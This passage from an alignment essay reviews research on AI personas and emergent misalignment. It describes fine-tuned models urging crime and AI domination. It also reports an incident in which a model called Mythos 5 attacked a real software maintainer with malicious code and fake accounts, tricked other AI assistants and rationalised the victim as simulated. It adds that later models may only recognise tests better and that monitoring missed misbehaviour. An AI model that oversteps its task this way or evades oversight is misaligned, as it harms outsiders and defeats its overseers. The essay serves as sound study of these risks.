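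The result of a coin-toss experiment is harder to explain as good manners. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin, then set a puzzle about dice if it lands heads or ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the user announces the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the experiment, the same network before post-training usually gave each result about an even chance. Because the model was writing the user's words, the Assistant's preferences seem to have affected more than the Assistant's own lines.

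Researchers can also look inside a network for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas. Some features are active when a network reads about secretive or sarcastic people, and if researchers artificially strengthen them, the Assistant becomes secretive or sarcastic. This is better evidence than a model's own statements, because it shows that a concept learned from human text can control what the Assistant does. But present methods may be best at finding features that a network has kept from pre-training, so researchers could be missing whatever is less human, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge.

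### How bad advice about cars produced a bank robber

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave some models a short extra round of training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, and sometimes argued that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one of several later studies to build on the experiment, recounts that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user wanted for educational purposes.

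Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

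The share of bad answers varies across studies, partly because researchers ask different questions and grade answers differently. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of general questions, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice from the same fields. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), training on medicine, finance or sports produced misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts outside those fields. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small model gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. Before that training, it had given good answers more than 95% of the time.

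Somebody who knowingly gives dangerous advice about brakes is more likely than most people to be a crook, which connects the advice to bank robbery even though one doesn't logically lead to the other. Wang and colleagues found signs of this connection inside GPT-4o. They searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the bad training, and found one they named the "toxic persona". According to Marks and colleagues, this feature is also active when the network processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better. Some other models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, referred to having a "bad boy persona".

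Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and after bad training it became about as malicious as the ordinary version. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that bad training only weakens a model's earlier safety training. The persona account doesn't fully fit the results either, because most of the models' answers were still acceptable. If 6,000 examples worked like the made-up calculation above, the network would be certain that the Assistant was malicious. But fine-tuning changes a network only gradually, and a careless or sarcastic adviser would also fit many of the examples.

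Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents to find where the features for bad characters came from. The features were most active on stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning models on these stories did not reliably make them malicious. Fine-tuning did make them malicious when another AI had first rewritten the same material as questions and answers, so either that form or the AI's way of writing seems to matter. The result fits the idea that a network can be trained on many stories about villains without becoming malicious, as long as nobody trains the Assistant to answer as a villain would.

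Stories about AI may influence the Assistant's behavior more than stories about human characters do, because the Assistant is also an AI. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

These experiments count against Yudkowsky's 2001 view that only a badly made machine would pick up its behaviour from human literature. Developers now begin making their most capable systems by training them to imitate human writing. But imitation does not favour kindness, because human writing contains both Lorrey's grateful child and Zero Powers's resentful genius, and a network learns to imitate both.

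### An attack on a real programmer

In the summer of 2026, a government test provided evidence from outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, could break into computers by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

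In the worst case, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated person who was part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the attack was no worse than a pretend one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They stopped the record just before the model submitted its code, then condensed its work up to that point into a summary, as developers routinely do in long tasks. To this summary they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that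 the internet was real. They let Mythos 5 carry on from the altered summary, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it went on attacking just as often, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

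A direct prohibition prevented most of the attacks, but information about the victim prevented none. That information alone would have stopped a kind person. Mythos 5 behaved more like an employee who will do anything the boss has not forbidden, and it occasionally attacked even when told not to. Bostrom's distinction between knowing what is right and being moved by it describes the replay well, because the model could usually identify what was wrong with the attack.

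However, it justified itself in quite a human way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. All the clearly bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

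Yudkowsky had explained self-serving beliefs as a product of tribal politics and did not expect a machine without that history to have them. Mythos 5's bad arguments served its task rather than its self-image. Training that rewards finished tasks might have produced them without any influence from human nature. Or the model may have learned to make excuses from human writing, which contains many examples. The replay does not show which explanation is correct, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

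### Did newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. In each scenario, the model had a legitimate target but could also attack somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
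| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked, but the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fake.

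The improvement in Anthropic's models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered whether it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it would act as its makers intended, in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently tell whether the later models behave better or are just better at noticing when they are being tested. Byrnes's argument about Approval Reward raises the same difficulty, since an AI that wants only to be seen following the rules will look good in any test it recognises.

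Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly explained holding back by reasoning that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 might have attacked if that had been easier, so its perfect score is less reassuring than it looks.

### What the behaviour shows

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes is not surprised that language models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces, because they imitate people and most people have Approval Reward. Optimists take this behaviour as a sign that kind AI is achievable, while pessimists reply that it is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more powerful. On who is right, Byrnes writes, "Beats me." He does not expect the same behaviour from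 every kind of AI, and he does not expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and he thinks these will have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it there. He doubts that Approval Reward can be fitted at all into the ideal goal-maximisers of economic theory. His distinction between kinds of AI explains why people who have different kinds in mind misunderstand each other.

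The most capable systems of 2026 first learn to imitate people, and developers then train them further by reinforcement, often rewarding success on long tasks, so they do not fit neatly into any one of these cases. Mythos 5 may show what happens when the two kinds of training conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good behaviour may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. If that is right, its answers came from the good character it had learned to imitate, and many of its actions came from the habit of getting things done.

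Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. In a shorter version of the essay, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the company is confident only that personas are an important part of that behaviour. Some people picture a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. In this picture, the network has alien aims and could drop the friendly character at any time. Others think the network, like a computer's operating system, has no aims, and that only the characters it runs can want anything.

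There are possibilities in between. Suppose a company rewards a network for keeping users talking. The network might learn to switch to a new character whenever a user seems bored. No single character would be trying to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would behave as if it were.

The evidence is mixed. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual conversation format, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file. A network with plans of its own would presumably have done something to further them. The coin experiment points slightly the other way, because the model's preferences showed up in words that were not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give a network more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no character. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but they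 did not have the impression that their account had become less useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, warn against thinking of AI as human or as a mere machine. They call the second mistake mechanomorphism. Garry Kasparov made it in 1989, when he told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him at chess and asked whether the interviewer could imagine one writing a novel or poetry. People also make it when they fear that an AI will follow its instructions blindly, like a runaway lawnmower, without realising that nobody wanted the result. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to know exactly what people want, but fear that it will not care.

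Mythos 5 fits this description fairly well, since it attacked people it could identify as real. But the same supplement dismisses the idea of a vengeful, overworked AI because nobody should assume without further argument that a machine has human emotions. Marks and colleagues give such an argument. If the Assistant is a humanlike character and believes that people have mistreated it, the network may portray it as resentful, and it may sabotage its developers. They therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if it mattered morally, whether or not it does. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept some of this reasoning, because they tell readers to look at how an AI is made, and developers train these AIs on human text.

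### The optimists' best reply

Optimists' best argument comes from emergent misalignment, even though it sounds like bad news. It suggests that traits go together in a model much as they do in people, so developers may not have to list every human value. They could train a model on a good sample of decent behaviour and expect much of the rest to follow.

This bears on the 2006 dispute between Yudkowsky and Hibbard. Yudkowsky was right that a teacher's examples do not logically determine how a machine will classify new cases. But a network trained on human writing seems to have a strong tendency to generalise in ways people recognise, such as from giving bad advice about cars to showing bad character more broadly. Hibbard hoped that a learning machine would classify things much as humans do, and learning by imitating human writing gives a better reason to expect this than he had.

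The damage has also been easy to repair. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 good examples to remove the misalignment from a model that had become malicious through training on insecure code. Vetter and colleagues reduced the share of misaligned answers to around 1% in some models by adjusting a single feature. Marks and colleagues add that if dangerous behaviour comes from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, researchers at least know what to look for inside a network.

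This is a good reply to the claim that a trained network's motives must be alien, but it is less convincing about superintelligence. Developers can repair a fault only if they notice it, and the models in these experiments were easy to catch because they gave plainly malicious answers to anyone who asked. Mythos 5 was harder to catch because it often gave acceptable answers while acting badly. It also misbehaved in a similar incident during one of Anthropic's own tests. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have flagged that behaviour, because the model's reasoning would have made it look acceptable.

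A decent human character may not suit an AI either. Marks and colleagues would like an AI to be comfortable with being switched off, altered or copied many times, and they note that few fictional characters have these traits. Most good people would object to all three. Developers who want such an AI will have to design much of its character themselves, although imitation supplies the rest.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

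Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made a proposal of this kind in August 2025. He told a conference in Las Vegas that people would be unable to keep a superintelligence submissive, and that developers should instead give it something like a mother's instincts. A baby controlling its mother was the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

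Moravec had also used mothers as an example, to show that a creature can serve others without resenting it. But Hinton thought that any capable AI would come to want survival and more control, whatever else it wanted, and he feared the result if it did not also care about people. He did not expect it to become maternal because people had made it or because it had read about mothers. He therefore accepted the critics' point that an AI will not care about people unless something makes it care. Unlike the expectation that machines will inherit human affection, his plan requires someone to build that care into the AI, and he admitted that he did not know how.

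Developers could start with language models, because human writing contains many portrayals of mothers and post-training could favour that character. But the replay of the Mythos 5 incident shows why convincing answers are not enough. A model might answer questions about looking after people very well and then neglect them in the middle of a long task. For the reinforcement-learning agents that Byrnes expects, programmers would have to write the maternal instinct into the reward, and they know no more about how to do that than about how to write Approval Reward.

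If the instinct did take hold, it might last. Hinton argued that an AI mother would not want to remove her maternal instinct, because she would not want her children to die. Omohundro's chess robot protects its love of chess by the same reasoning, though a maternal instinct is more worth protecting. The AI would also preserve any mistake in the instinct, such as caring for some people and not others, as real mothers usually do.

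The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton had framed the matter wrongly and wanted AI that protects people's dignity and their ability to run their own lives. Hinton's analogy puts people in the position of babies, who can get their mothers to feed them at night but have very little say in larger decisions, such as where the family lives.
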